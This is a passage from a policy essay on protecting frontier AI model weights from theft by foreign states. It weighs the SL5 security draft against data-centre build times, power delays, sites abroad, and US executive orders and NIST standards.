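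Nevo thought the government would need to coordinate this effort over two to three years, starting in 2025. Starting with small pilots makes technical sense because mistakes cost less in a small building, but most frontier training would stay on ordinary campuses until the last stage. Companies are already ordering chips and pouring concrete for those campuses, so a developer that waits for the pilot results may have to convert what it has built.

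### Building security in or adding it later

IAPS drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security for its view that retrofitting security costs more than building it in from the start, but its summary gives no figures. The view is plausible. Adding a shielded shell to a working hall means cutting every pipe and cable that passes through the wall, perhaps with the machines switched off, and engineers have no practical way to add security features to a finished chip.

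The closest evidence is about offices. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) warned landlords that upgrading an old SCIF to the current rules may cost more than rebuilding it completely, because the rules affect the walls and internal structure. The firm gave no amounts either, and a rented office has little in common with a hall full of AI chips.

No published study appears to estimate the cost of SL5 for a gigawatt campus. The only public figure, Nevo's "tens of billions", covers whole sites, including chips, so any claim that SL5 would add 5 per cent to the price of a campus, or double it, is a guess.

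A developer can still work out what it would need to know. Suppose that building the slow measures in costs P, that adding them later costs R, and that the developer will need them with probability q. Building them in costs P whatever happens, while waiting costs q × R on average. Preparation is therefore cheaper when

q > P / R

If the measures cost $1 billion now and $4 billion later, a developer should build them in if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance of needing them. These amounts are invented, and their ratio matters more than their size. The formula also leaves out time. A retrofit that shuts a campus for several months could cost more in lost computing than in construction, which would justify building the measures in at a lower probability.

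But a developer that installs security measures early may choose the wrong ones. The only SL5 standard is a first draft, and guidance on AI data centres from NIST, the American standards agency, was still in draft in July 2026. If there is an even chance that the early measures prove useless and the developer must pay for the full retrofit anyway, the threshold in the example rises from 25 to 50 per cent. This risk favours spending first on features that would be useful under almost any standard, such as spare space, accessible cable routes and walls that can take the weight of shielding.

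### How much slower research would be

Engineers could estimate how much state-level security would add to cost and construction time. The friction it would add to research is harder to estimate, and all the public claims about it are judgements rather than measurements.

One AI safety researcher, who wants companies to adopt state-level security, argued that people in the field greatly underestimate how much it would slow them down. The slowdown would come mainly from restricted access. Every person or AI system that can experiment freely with the newest model adds to the risk, so a secure company has to limit how many people can experiment with it and what kinds of experiment they run. Researchers would have to wait for approval to run certain tests or install a tool. They might not be allowed to take large amounts of data out of an experiment, in case it revealed something about the weights.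 They would also see fewer results from other teams and have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with, and the frustration would damage the shared purpose that had made the company fast.

Safety research might suffer more than work on making models stronger. Much safety research involves experimenting on the most capable model available, which requires the broad access that state-level security removes. The delay from added security would give a company more time to make its model safe, but each month of that time could be less useful.

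Nevo disputed that SL5 would put a whole company into a SCIF, telling AI Frontiers that most staff don't need to read the weights directly. He said only the small groups who work on the full model would face the strictest rules, though he accepted that most people in those groups would dislike them.

The draft standard partly supports him. Outside the enclaves but inside the isolated network, researchers can try out code that hasn't passed full human review. The protected models can also design and run experiments in confined environments, so staff can keep their best AI assistant. But the draft requires secure rooms for everyone with access to this network. People could work from an office in San Francisco, provided the company had rebuilt it to the same rules as the data centre.

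An enclave would severely restrict how engineers work. They could run only code that had been tested and digitally signed, and they couldn't write and run code interactively. This would slow interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, because it needs direct access to the weights and usually proceeds by trial and error. For example, if each attempt takes an hour and approval takes a day, a researcher who could try eight ideas a day could now try only one. Someone who submits a prepared batch of experiments every week might hardly notice the delay.

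The slowdown depends on how many people work in the enclaves and how quickly the company approves their code. A developer could measure it by having one team follow the draft's rules for a few months. Until somebody does, both Aschenbrenner's estimate of 10 per cent and the claim that research would stop are guesses.

That last possibility came up in an online exchange between another AI safety researcher and a critic who had worked in formal security. The researcher argued that a developer whose AI makes research ten times as fast needs state-proof security to protect its weights, and soon afterwards also to protect its methods and prevent unauthorised use of the model inside the company. "State-proof" meant an 80 to 90 per cent chance that an operation among China's three highest cyber priorities of the year would fail to steal the weights within two years.

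The critic replied that no set of measures could provide that for a file in constant use, and did not believe any company would adopt these measures. Either the isolated network or the demands on suppliers would be enough to rule them out. In the critic's experience, clients asked for high assurance, refused when they heard what it would take, and then usually installed something much weaker and called it equivalent. The critic argued that security that worked would more or less shut a developer down and hand its position to a less careful rival. The critic would rather prepare for the consequences of theft, but doubted that companies would do this either, because they would first have to admit that their defences were likely to fail.

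Under the researcher's definition, the break-even formula gives a maximum justified delay of 3.0 to 3.6 months for a developer with an eight-month lead, no residual lead and a 50 per cent risk of theft without strong security. If the critic is right and the risk falls only to 40 per cent, the maximum is 1.3 months, and friction from the measures would probably delay the developer by far more than that.

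I think the critic is too pessimistic about what engineers can build but closer to right about what a company would accept. RAND now claims that a data centre can be made to resist state theft, but only by fixing the software and cutting off most users. A frontier developer that did this to all its machines would indeed stop developing. The SL5 draft limits the damage by applying the strictest rules to only a few models. It would still demand discipline from a company whose staff were under pressure to release the next model, and the critic's experience of weak substitutes is most relevant there.

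### Disagreement about what SL5 requires

The experts whom RAND interviewed for its 2024 report were just as divided. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a determined state. If either group is right, the shielded halls are a waste of money, because they would be unnecessary in the first case and would do little in the second.

Some of the disagreement is over measures that could either strengthen or weaken security. RAND's list for SL5 includes strict limits on who may supply software, such as allowing only the developer itself or an extremely reliable source. Frontier developers use many outside programs, some of which volunteers maintain in their spare time, so attackers have many places to hide malicious code. But if a company writes its own replacements, far fewer people will use them and find their mistakes, so it might exchange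 a small risk of sabotage for a larger number of ordinary flaws. It would also need to hire more programmers, any of whom could be a spy. AI tools may help the company find flaws in its code, though attackers can use them too.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the SL5 draft doesn't resolve the disagreement. They also ask whether commercial encryption is strong enough or developers need devices that the National Security Agency certifies for government use. They don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time. They say the building rules a developer needs depend on what it wants to prevent. A company that only wants to stop the theft of weights needs fewer rules than one that also wants to protect its methods and prevent sabotage.

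They also haven't decided whether an enclave needs its own racks, its own room or its own building. A developer can buy racks late in a project and perhaps rearrange the rooms, but it must know about a separate building before it lays the foundations.

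## How fast campuses are built and where security would delay them

Developers build fast, so they lay those foundations early. At four well-documented American sites, the first large group of chips was running 4 to 17 months after work began. Taking six more months to construct a stronger building would have more than doubled the shortest schedule, but it might not have delayed a site that was still waiting for electricity.

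### Four build times

A campus's build time depends on which events mark the start and end of construction. Epoch AI, which estimates dates from satellite images, permits and company statements, measures from the first visible land clearing or construction to the first sign that a building is running. Without better evidence, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is on. Some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, and others when its chips first go online.

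| Site | Start | Finish | Time | What probably came last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | New road at an empty factory, 24 April 2024 | 100,000 chips online, 2 September 2024 | 4 months | Unclear |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Land clearing beside an existing building, 28 February 2025 | First 110,000 chips online, about 19 October 2025 | 8 months | Gas turbines |
| Stargate, Abilene, first building | Land clearing, 31 May 2024 | Whole building running, about 26 September 2025 | 16 months | Interior work and chip installation |
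| Prometheus, Ohio, southern tents | Start of construction, April to August 2025 | Four of six tents running by 31 August 2026 | 12 to 17 months | Gas power plant |

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its campus fastest by moving into an old Electrolux factory. Musk said in a post quoted by Fortune (2024) that the job took 122 days "from start to finish". Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the start nine days earlier, when a new road appeared on the site. According to Nvidia, as cited by Lockwood, only 19 days passed between the arrival of the first rack of chips and the start of training. For the other hundred days or so, xAI was preparing the building, its power and its cooling, or waiting for chips, and the public record doesn't show which took longest. The grid probably didn't delay xAI, which relied heavily on portable gas generators and still hadn't finished connecting the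 second substation six months after the opening.

Colossus 2 shows how much a campus's reported build time depends on when the count starts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* implies 233 days from land clearing to the first group of chips. SpaceX claimed 91 days in its stock market filing, according to the newsletter article *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*. If both counts end on the same day, SpaceX's begins in July 2025, nearly five months after the land clearing. Both figures are well below the around 15 months that SemiAnalysis gives for comparable sites, as reported in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

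The gas turbines seem to have determined the date of the first chips at Colossus 2. In early September 2025 the site had 121 chillers and a connected battery, but the turbines were not fully connected. Six weeks later they were, and Epoch AI dates the first chips to that point. xAI had put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

Abilene, in Texas, is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion programme by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The 16 months in the table come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives 12 months for the same work because it counts from when the walls began to go up. Power was ready in time because a substation from 2022, expanded in 2024, could supply the first two buildings. Racks began to arrive in June 2025 and the interior work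 was due to end in September, so these tasks probably determined the completion date.

The same pattern seems to have continued at Abilene. The third and fourth buildings looked complete from above in March 2026, but Oracle reported a month later that only the first two were running. In July the large new substation looked finished while work continued inside the last four buildings. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the last two followed around 1 November, though Oracle hadn't confirmed this when Kern (2026) reviewed the project in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. The grid did limit the campus's size. The Information reported that the grid could supply no more than eight buildings without new transmission lines, which would take years to build.

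Meta's Prometheus campus went furthest in replacing ordinary buildings. According to Fast Company, Mark Zuckerberg said he didn't want his staff to "take four years to build these concrete buildings", so Meta put chips in weatherproof tents. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* reports that the first five conventional buildings on the campus took two to three years. It dates the start of the tents to 2026, but the city permits described in Baxtel's *Meta* show work from April to August 2025, and satellite images support the earlier date. Meta also left out backup diesel generators, as Data Centre Magazine (2026) noted.

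The tents then had to wait for electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, five of the six southern tents looked structurally complete in May 2026. Infrared video from the end of August showed heat coming from four of the six, while the gas plant next door ran at about 69 per cent of its capacity. Twelve more tents to the north were finished but had no power. Epoch AI expected six of these to start by the end of November 2026 and the other six to wait until July 2028, when their power plant is due.

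Ordinary delays at these sites can be as long as the delays from security. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would pass a gigawatt in February 2026 and Abilene in July. Later estimates suggest that both were about four months late. In the break-even example, a developer with an eight-month lead could lose 3.6 months of it to security.

### Waiting for power

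These four sites are unusual because their owners found ways around the grid or had a substation ready. Many other developers are still waiting. In early 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 per cent of the large data centres scheduled for that year to open late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition (Latitude Media, 2026). Developers planned 16 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide, but only 5 gigawatts were under construction. Sightline also found that developers who had secured power and equipment early were opening quickly (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026).

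SemiAnalysis considers talk of delays overblown. It attributes the real delays to speculative projects with unrealistic dates and to inexperienced developers who don't allow for late suppliers or bad weather. If so, a well-run frontier developer has less spare time in its schedule than industry averages suggest.

Texas shows how hard it can be to predict when power will arrive. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections and paused approvals. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, then delayed its first batch review of large requests (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The requests total an estimated 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, and the chair of the state's utility commission said much of that load would never come.

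In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres too (National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, 2026). That order reached further than the grid pause. Gas generators need air permits, so it could also hold up a developer that had planned to avoid the grid by building its own power plant.

The agency resumed its reviews on 16 November, and the first permit apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project. But Abbott had paused grid approvals until the audit was complete, and ERCOT did not plan to report its findings until 10 December, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Abbott had also lost his bid for re-election. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that his successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office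 in January 2027 and has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers adopt stricter rules.

Other regions are trying to shorten the wait. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes new rules proposed by six regional grid operators. One of them, PJM, which covers much of the eastern United States, wants to study each request within 12 months, about half the time it takes now. It expects to take the first applications in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. A campus in that first group would get its answer around the end of 2028, and any new lines it needed would still have to be built.

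Many developers prefer to generate their own power. At least three of Stargate's seven American sites will use on-site gas plants, which probably saves time but costs more, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Cleanview estimated that American data centres had about 2 gigawatts of such off-grid power in 2026 and could have 13 by the end of 2027.

### When a stronger building costs no time

A campus can open only when its building, power and chips are all ready, so the slowest determines when it opens. Suppose all the work starts at the same time and the chips arrive in time. An ordinary building takes 12 months, and one hardened against state theft takes 18.

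| Power is ready in | Opening with an ordinary building | Opening with a hardened building | Delay from security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 24 | Month 24 | Month 24 | None |
| Month 15 | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months |
| Month 10 | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |

If power arrives in month 24, the ordinary building stands empty for a year and the hardened one for six months. Both open on the same day. If on-site generators are ready in month 10, the building is on the critical path, and each extra month of construction delays the opening by a month. For a building that takes b months normally and h months when hardened, with power ready in month p, the delay is

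max(h, p) − max(b, p)

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers.

The six northern tents that must wait until 2028 are close to the first row. They looked finished in August 2026, about 22 months before Epoch AI expects them to have power. If that date is right, Meta could have spent another year and a half building solid, shielded halls without opening any later. Colossus 1 is at the other extreme, because its schedule was four months and almost any serious work on the walls would have delayed its opening. Abilene's first buildings would also have opened later, because the work inside them was already the slowest task.

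Security may therefore add little delay at a site that is waiting for power, but a lot at a site built around fast power or a converted building. Frontier developers favour the second kind. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity and part of Colossus 2's. The walls, substations and cable routes at Colossus 1 were already in place, so any structural protection Anthropic wanted there would have to be retrofitted.

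A developer can't always use the spare time, because it has to choose the hardened design at the beginning, when it may not know when power will arrive. If power is equally likely to arrive in month 10 or month 24, the hardened building causes an average delay of three months. A pause like the one in Texas creates spare time unexpectedly, which is little help to a developer that has already ordered ordinary walls.

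A developer with a year to wait for grid power may also buy gas turbines instead of using the year to build stronger walls. In the example, turbines bring the opening forward from month 24 to month 12 with an ordinary building, or to month 18 with a hardened one. Hardening therefore delays a campus with turbines by six months, but the hardened campus still opens six months before an ordinary one that waits for the grid.

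Delay also costs money. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a campus costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If that hardware loses its value evenly over five years, each month it sits idle costs $500 million per gigawatt. A developer that has already received the chips for a one-gigawatt campus should therefore be willing to pay nearly $3 billion to avoid a six-month delay, for example by hiring a second building crew. Developers can reduce the cost of a delay by ordering the chips later, if the supplier allows it.

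### Workers, suppliers and inspectors

A secure campus would compete for workers and equipment that are already scarce, which could delay even a site that is waiting for power. The example leaves this out because it assumes that hardening a building affects only the building.

Tom's Hardware reported that 40 per cent of AI data centre sites may be delayed, and that construction executives say sites lack electricians and pipe fitters. OpenAI and Oracle replied that their projects were on schedule. If security rules allowed only vetted people to do this work, developers would have fewer workers to choose from. There seem to be no public figures on how many electricians could pass the vetting or how long it would take.

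Builders who can shield a large hall are probably even scarcer. Suppose one crew needs two months per building. It would take 16 months to shield a campus of eight buildings like Abilene, where the buildings came into use over about 13 months. A second crew would prevent the delay but might have to come from another site. A single developer could hire enough people by paying more, but if a law required shielding at every new campus, all developers would need the same crews at once.

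Restricting suppliers could delay a campus even when the building schedule has plenty of slack. Transformers, which change the voltage of incoming power, were so hard to get that an OpenAI manager told The Information they had almost considered assembling their own. Suppose a security rule excludes some manufacturers and the rest take four months longer to deliver. If the transformers were already the last part of the power supply to arrive, a campus that expected power in month 24 would open in month 28, even with a year of slack in the building schedule.

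Inspection might cause the longest delay. Approval of ordinary secure rooms typically takes 12 to 18 months. If an AI campus had to wait that long after construction before installing its chips, the hardened building in the example would be ready in months 30 to 36, and even the site with slow power would open 6 to 12 months late. A developer could avoid most of this delay by certifying its own building, as the SL5 draft proposes, or by having inspectors approve each stage during construction.

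Builders can add walls, doors and cable routes while they wait for grid power, so the argument from spare time is sound for these. It is weaker for vetted workers and approved transformers, because a shortage of either can delay the power supply as well as the building.

### Building abroad to save time

Developers can also look abroad for faster access to power. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centres there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that some countries offer plentiful energy, quick permits, rapid access to power and large subsidies, and that Gulf governments also have money to invest, which matters to developers that depend on private capital.

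Brookings doesn't estimate how many months a developer would save by building in the Gulf, and notes that the United States already has one of the fastest times to power in the world. A Gulf site might save a year or more over a campus at the back of an American grid queue, but it might save nothing over Colossus 2, where xAI had the first chips running in eight months. Permit reform or building on federal land would shrink the Gulf's advantage if it shortened the wait in the United States.

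A campus abroad gives spies and insiders another place to steal weights, and it adds risks that better site security can't remove. The host government may have legal powers to make companies hand over data or change how they operate. If much of the American AI industry came to depend on campuses in one country, that country could use them as leverage in a dispute. Thieves might also take the chips, some of which are small enough to smuggle.

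The buildings may also come under attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, cutting power and setting off fire suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. Iranian state media said Iran had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Underground halls and air defences would help, but they are expensive and might not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

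Supporters of building abroad can reply that not every campus needs to hold a developer's most valuable models. Brookings accepts that none of these risks necessarily rules out a foreign site, and thinks the decision depends on the work done there. For example, a company could train its models at home and run them near foreign customers, who would get faster answers. This protects the training methods better than the weights, because a site needs a model's weights to run it. The arrangement works best if the company sends only older models abroad, since rivals would gain less by stealing them.

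Another possible reply is that American campuses can't keep out a determined state either, so moving abroad adds little risk. This reply gets weaker as security at home improves, which the break-even formula can illustrate with invented probabilities. Suppose a developer has an eight-month lead, a theft would erase all of it, and going abroad raises the chance of theft from 50 to 60 per cent. The foreign campus would then have to add at least two months to the lead to be worthwhile. If the developer had first secured its American campus well enough to cut the risk there to 10 per cent, and the risk abroad were 50 per cent, the foreign campus would have to add at least 6.4 months.

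The supporters' best argument may be about money. If a Gulf government pays for a campus that the developer couldn't otherwise afford, the developer gets a whole campus's computing power, which is a much larger gain than opening a campus a few months sooner. But the government would probably expect some say in how the developer uses the site, and the developer would find it hard to leave after spending tens of billions of dollars there.

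## How governments have traded speed against security

Gulf governments that offer developers quick permits and cheap power will probably want something in return. The American government could bargain in the same way, since it owns land, issues permits and can lend money for power plants. Some policy writers want it to help developers build their campuses sooner if they agree to protect them against theft by a foreign state.

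### Special Compute Zones

IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's essay, proposed such a bargain in early 2025. Its "Special Compute Zones" would be regions where developers could quickly build campuses of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest campuses at the time. The zones could include federal land, the sites of nuclear plants and retiring coal plants, and areas with good prospects for geothermal power.

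The government would shorten environmental reviews and help finance new kinds of power plant. It would also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president intervene in the economy for national defence, to put these campuses' orders for gas turbines and transformers at the front of manufacturers' queues. The largest turbine maker had reportedly sold out beyond 2030, so priority could save years. Some of the promised time savings are legally uncertain. IFP argued that the Act might let agencies skip environmental reviews, but acknowledged that projects under the Act had always gone through them.

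In return, developers and data centre operators would have to invest enough in their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks to resist the most sophisticated attackers. IFP named seven existing standards and programmes that this should include:

| Requirement | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, Level 3 | How defence contractors protect sensitive unclassified information from state-backed hackers |
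| Zero Trust Maturity Model, "Optimal" level | Automated monitoring, and access only to what each person or program needs |
| FedRAMP High | Cloud services that hold highly sensitive unclassified data |
| NIST's Secure Software Development Framework | Avoiding flaws while writing software |
| NIST's AI addendum to that framework | The same for powerful AI models |
| NIST SP 800-171 | Protecting sensitive unclassified information |
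| FIPS 140-3 | Hardware that processes and protects sensitive data |

The list falls well short of the aim. Three of the seven items concern unclassified information, whereas SL5 calls for the level of protection the government requires for its most sensitive secrets. As IFP describes them, none of the seven requires a shielded hall, a cap on outgoing traffic or an enclave for model weights. A developer could probably meet most of these requirements without changing its building, so they would add paperwork and slow research somewhat but delay construction little.

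IFP called the standards a useful baseline but said they were neither complete nor well targeted. It wanted the government to help directly. Intelligence agencies would warn companies about weaknesses, screen staff, track equipment shipments and advise on the design of secure data centres. NIST would work out what FIPS 140-3 lacks for AI hardware. A team from agencies such as the National Security Agency and the FBI would regularly attack the campuses with the most sophisticated known methods to test their security.

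That last measure, having a government team try to steal the weights, may matter most to the bargain. A requirement to "resist the most sophisticated attackers" is hard to write into a contract because nobody can verify it from documents alone. If the team succeeds, the developer has clearly not met the requirement.

### When a developer would accept

In the earlier construction example, a hardened building takes 18 months, an ordinary one takes 12, and the slowest site waits until month 24 for power. If government help brings power to that site by month 15, a developer that accepts the security conditions can open a hardened building in month 18, six months earlier than it could without help.

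If the government gave the same help without conditions, the developer would put up an ordinary building and open in month 15. The developer would then have no reason to accept security conditions, and hardening the building would add three months to the schedule, whereas it added none while the site was waiting for the grid. A government will therefore find it harder to get security if it speeds up permits before asking for it.

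The bargain also appeals only to developers that need the help. A developer with its own gas turbines could open an ordinary building in month 12, so joining the scheme would delay its opening by six months. Faster grid connections wouldn't persuade such a developer to join, though a better place in the queue for turbines might.

Even a developer that opens a campus six months earlier has to weigh that gain against slower research under tighter security. If each month of earlier opening adds half a month to its lead, its lead grows by three months, which a 10 per cent slowdown in research would erase in two and a half years. The bargain is much easier to accept if the developer can put off most of the slowdown until a model needs SL5, as the SL5 Task Force intends.

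The developer gets its permits and power plant at the start but must keep the campus secure for years afterwards, so the government needs a penalty it can use later. IFP pointed to the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories. Companies had to show how they would protect their manufacturing processes and research data, and the Commerce Department can demand regular reports and take money back from companies that break the conditions. The same approach should work for loans to AI campuses. It is weaker for permits, because a government is unlikely to shut down a working gigawatt campus over a missed security audit.

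### Executive Order 14141

President Joe Biden had already ordered a version of this bargain on 14 January 2025, in his last week in office. The White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), or Executive Order 14141, directed the Defense and Energy departments each to find, if possible, at least three sites on their own land where companies could build and run frontier AI data centres by the end of 2027. Agencies were to aim to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025. The companies would pay all the costs and buy enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour.

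Security came into the process at four points. Companies applying for a site had to submit a security plan, including rules on which people and materials could enter. The departments then had to consider security as one of 16 criteria in choosing winners. The leases would require winners to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, and the order expressly included model weights among the things to protect. Finally, the Defense Department had a year to write stricter rules, with penalties, for protecting computing hardware on its sites, and the Energy Department had to impose essentially the same rules on its own sites.

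The lease terms also required companies to report who was investing in the site and the models, and to limit the role of anyone the departments objected to on national security grounds. Companies had to cooperate with the government's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in assessing the risks of models developed or stored at the site.

Biden set tight deadlines for both construction and security:

| Date | What the order called for |
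|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Invitations to bid, to close within 30 days |
| 30 June 2025 | Announcement of winners; lease terms, including security standards |
| 1 January 2026 | Target for starting construction |
| 14 January 2026 | Deadline for the Defense Department's hardware rules |
| 31 December 2027 | Target for running at full capacity |

The security deadlines came rather late for the builders. Companies would have submitted their security plans about two months before the lease terms were due, and could have broken ground two weeks before the hardware rules were due. Starting construction before the hardware rules might have done little harm to the building, since chips arrive long after the foundations are laid. But a rule issued in January 2026 would probably have come too late to change the chips that a campus needed by the end of 2027.

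It is also unclear how strong the protection would have been. The hardware rules had to require the appropriate high-impact standards from FedRAMP, the cloud security programme on IFP's list, but Biden named no security level or class of attacker for the lease terms that covered model weights. He told NIST to choose from the "available standards and guidelines", and the Foundation for American Innovation later found that widely used standards did not fit sites that train frontier models. IFP judged the requirements too weak to protect the most important technology from theft. Biden also told the AI Safety Institute to write security guidelines for frontier training, which might have partly made up for these weaknesses. But the departments had to include the lease terms only as far as they thought this consistent with national defence, national security or the public interest.

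The conditions applied only to companies that leased federal sites. A developer could avoid all of them by building on private land, as xAI did in Memphis.

### What the July 2025 order changed

President Donald Trump cancelled all of Biden's order on 23 July 2025. One sentence in the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), Executive Order 14318, revokes it without giving a reason. The only explanation, in the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), is a complaint about "pages of DEI and climate requirements". Biden's order did have climate requirements, such as the clean power rule, but it also had security conditions, which the fact sheet does not mention.

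Trump kept the parts that made construction faster. The Interior and Energy departments still offer land for data centres, and the Defense Department can lease land on military bases. Trump told agencies to find or create exemptions from long environmental reviews and to fast-track permits for large projects. He also added financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output.

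| | Order 14141, January 2025 | Order 14318, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Yes | Yes |
| Faster permits | Mainly for federal sites | For large projects generally |
| New financial support | Agencies review existing loan powers | Loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
| Clean power rule | Yes | No |
| Applicants' security plans | Yes | No |
| Security standards for model weights | Yes | No |
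| Special rules for computing hardware | Due within a year | No |

The remaining security provisions are general. Agencies should offer existing financial support in ways consistent with national security, and leases on military bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations". A data centre can qualify for help because it protects national security, because it needs more than 100 megawatts, or because its sponsor has committed at least $500 million. Any frontier campus easily passes the last two tests, so its owner can qualify without saying anything about security.

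IFP had asked Trump for a new order to fix three faults in Biden's order: it did too little to speed up permits and supplies, it required clean power, and its security requirements were too weak. Trump acted on permits and dropped the clean power rule, but he removed the security requirements instead of strengthening them.

This was a lost opportunity for anyone who favours the bargain, because the July order reaches many more projects than Biden's did. Security conditions on its loans and fast-track permits could have covered campuses on private land as well. The order doesn't forbid agencies from writing security terms into individual leases and loans, but they no longer have instructions to do so.

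There is a security argument for helping developers without conditions. IAPS expected power shortages and slow permits to push many AI data centres outside the West, where they would be especially vulnerable. If faster permits keep a campus in the United States, they may protect its weights better than strict rules that send it to the Gulf. I think this is a good argument for helping developers, but not for dropping every condition. A developer that gains six months from the government's help can accept some security work and still be better off.

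The revocation doesn't show that the security conditions were too slow or expensive, because no company had time to build a campus under all of them. Biden's order lasted six months, and when it was revoked, the hardware rules were not yet due and the target date for starting construction was more than five months away. Trump's stated objections were about other things. The revocation does show that his administration did not value the conditions enough to keep them when it revoked an order it disliked. Estimating how many months they would have added would require comparing similar campuses built with and without them, or at least one developer's schedules for both designs.

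### The AI Action Plan

On the same day, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which puts more emphasis on preventing theft than the permitting order does. Its introduction says the United States must prevent its advanced technologies from being "misused or stolen", and one section is headed "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage".

Under that heading, the White House (2025) wrote that data centres running AI on the government's most sensitive data must be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to the definition of SL5. The plan recommends that defence and intelligence officials, the National Security Council and NIST create new technical standards with industry, and that agencies make more use of classified computing systems. Despite the heading, this section names no site, budget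 or completion date.

The plan is much less strict with commercial developers. It recommends that agencies work with leading companies to protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. IFP wanted the government to give similar help, but it also wanted companies to accept duties in return, which the plan does not require.

The plan's section on permits promises faster construction "while Guaranteeing Security", but it uses "security" in a narrower sense. It calls for AI computing to be built on American products, and for the supporting power and telecommunications systems to be free of information technology from foreign adversaries. This could stop a rival from hiding a backdoor in the equipment, but it doesn't protect against bribed engineers or stolen passwords. Excluding suppliers of scarce equipment might also slow construction, and the plan doesn't estimate the delay.

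The plan recommends removing "all extraneous policy requirements" from the CHIPS programme, which is IFP's example of security conditions on federal money. It does not define whether any security requirements count as extraneous, but the recommendation makes it seem less likely that the same administration would attach a long list of new duties to data centre loans.

The plan in effect reserves state-level security for the government's own use of AI and leaves commercial campuses to their owners. This division is weak because the government's models will probably come from those campuses. IFP expected much of the Defense Department's future AI to be models that private companies had trained in privately operated data centres. A thief could copy such a model there before the military installed it under stronger security.

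The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a congressional committee in January 2026 that the administration's plan had three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. Secure data centres were not among them, but a summary for Congress leaves things out, and work on the security standard continued.

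### The unfinished federal standard

NIST took up the standard slowly. Its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) slides listed the standard among the agency's tasks under the plan in March 2026. In July, NIST held a two-day online workshop, which *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) announced as part of the agency's effort to develop standards for secure AI data centres. Four days after the workshop ended, NIST published a first draft for comment, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026).

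Guo and Tomlinson compared AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and looked for threats that the guidance doesn't cover. They divided a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management. The access zone, for example, has a much larger role in an AI data centre than in a supercomputer. The analysis is meant to inform later guidelines, not to serve as a standard, and those guidelines would become part of a wider security framework.

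The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson left the site perimeter, building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a companion project. That order makes sense for NIST's computer security specialists but not for builders, who have to settle the walls, cable routes and suppliers first. The SL5 Task Force's private draft of March 2026 already had detailed rules for walls and doors.

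The comment period on NIST's preliminary analysis ended on 25 September 2026, fourteen months after the Action Plan appeared. A developer that broke ground the day the plan appeared, and matched the pace of the faster sites described earlier, could have finished its first buildings before then.

The guidelines also would not automatically bind anyone who runs a frontier campus. Private companies may use NIST's publication voluntarily. The government's national security systems, for which the Action Plan wanted high-security data centres, are exempt unless the officials responsible for them expressly approve its use. A company would have to follow the guidelines only if a law, contract, loan or lease required it to, as Biden's leases would have done on federal land.

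Someone would also have to check that companies complied. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that data centres are not designated as critical infrastructure, a status that brings federal coordination and security standards. As a result, no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to them, coordinating with the industry or leading the response to an attack. The paper focuses mainly on keeping data centres running, but the same gap would hamper efforts to prevent theft. The Energy and Defense departments can negotiate security terms for their own land, but a developer on private land that was willing to trade stronger protection for faster permits would have no obvious agency to negotiate with.

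## What developers have promised and what they have delayed

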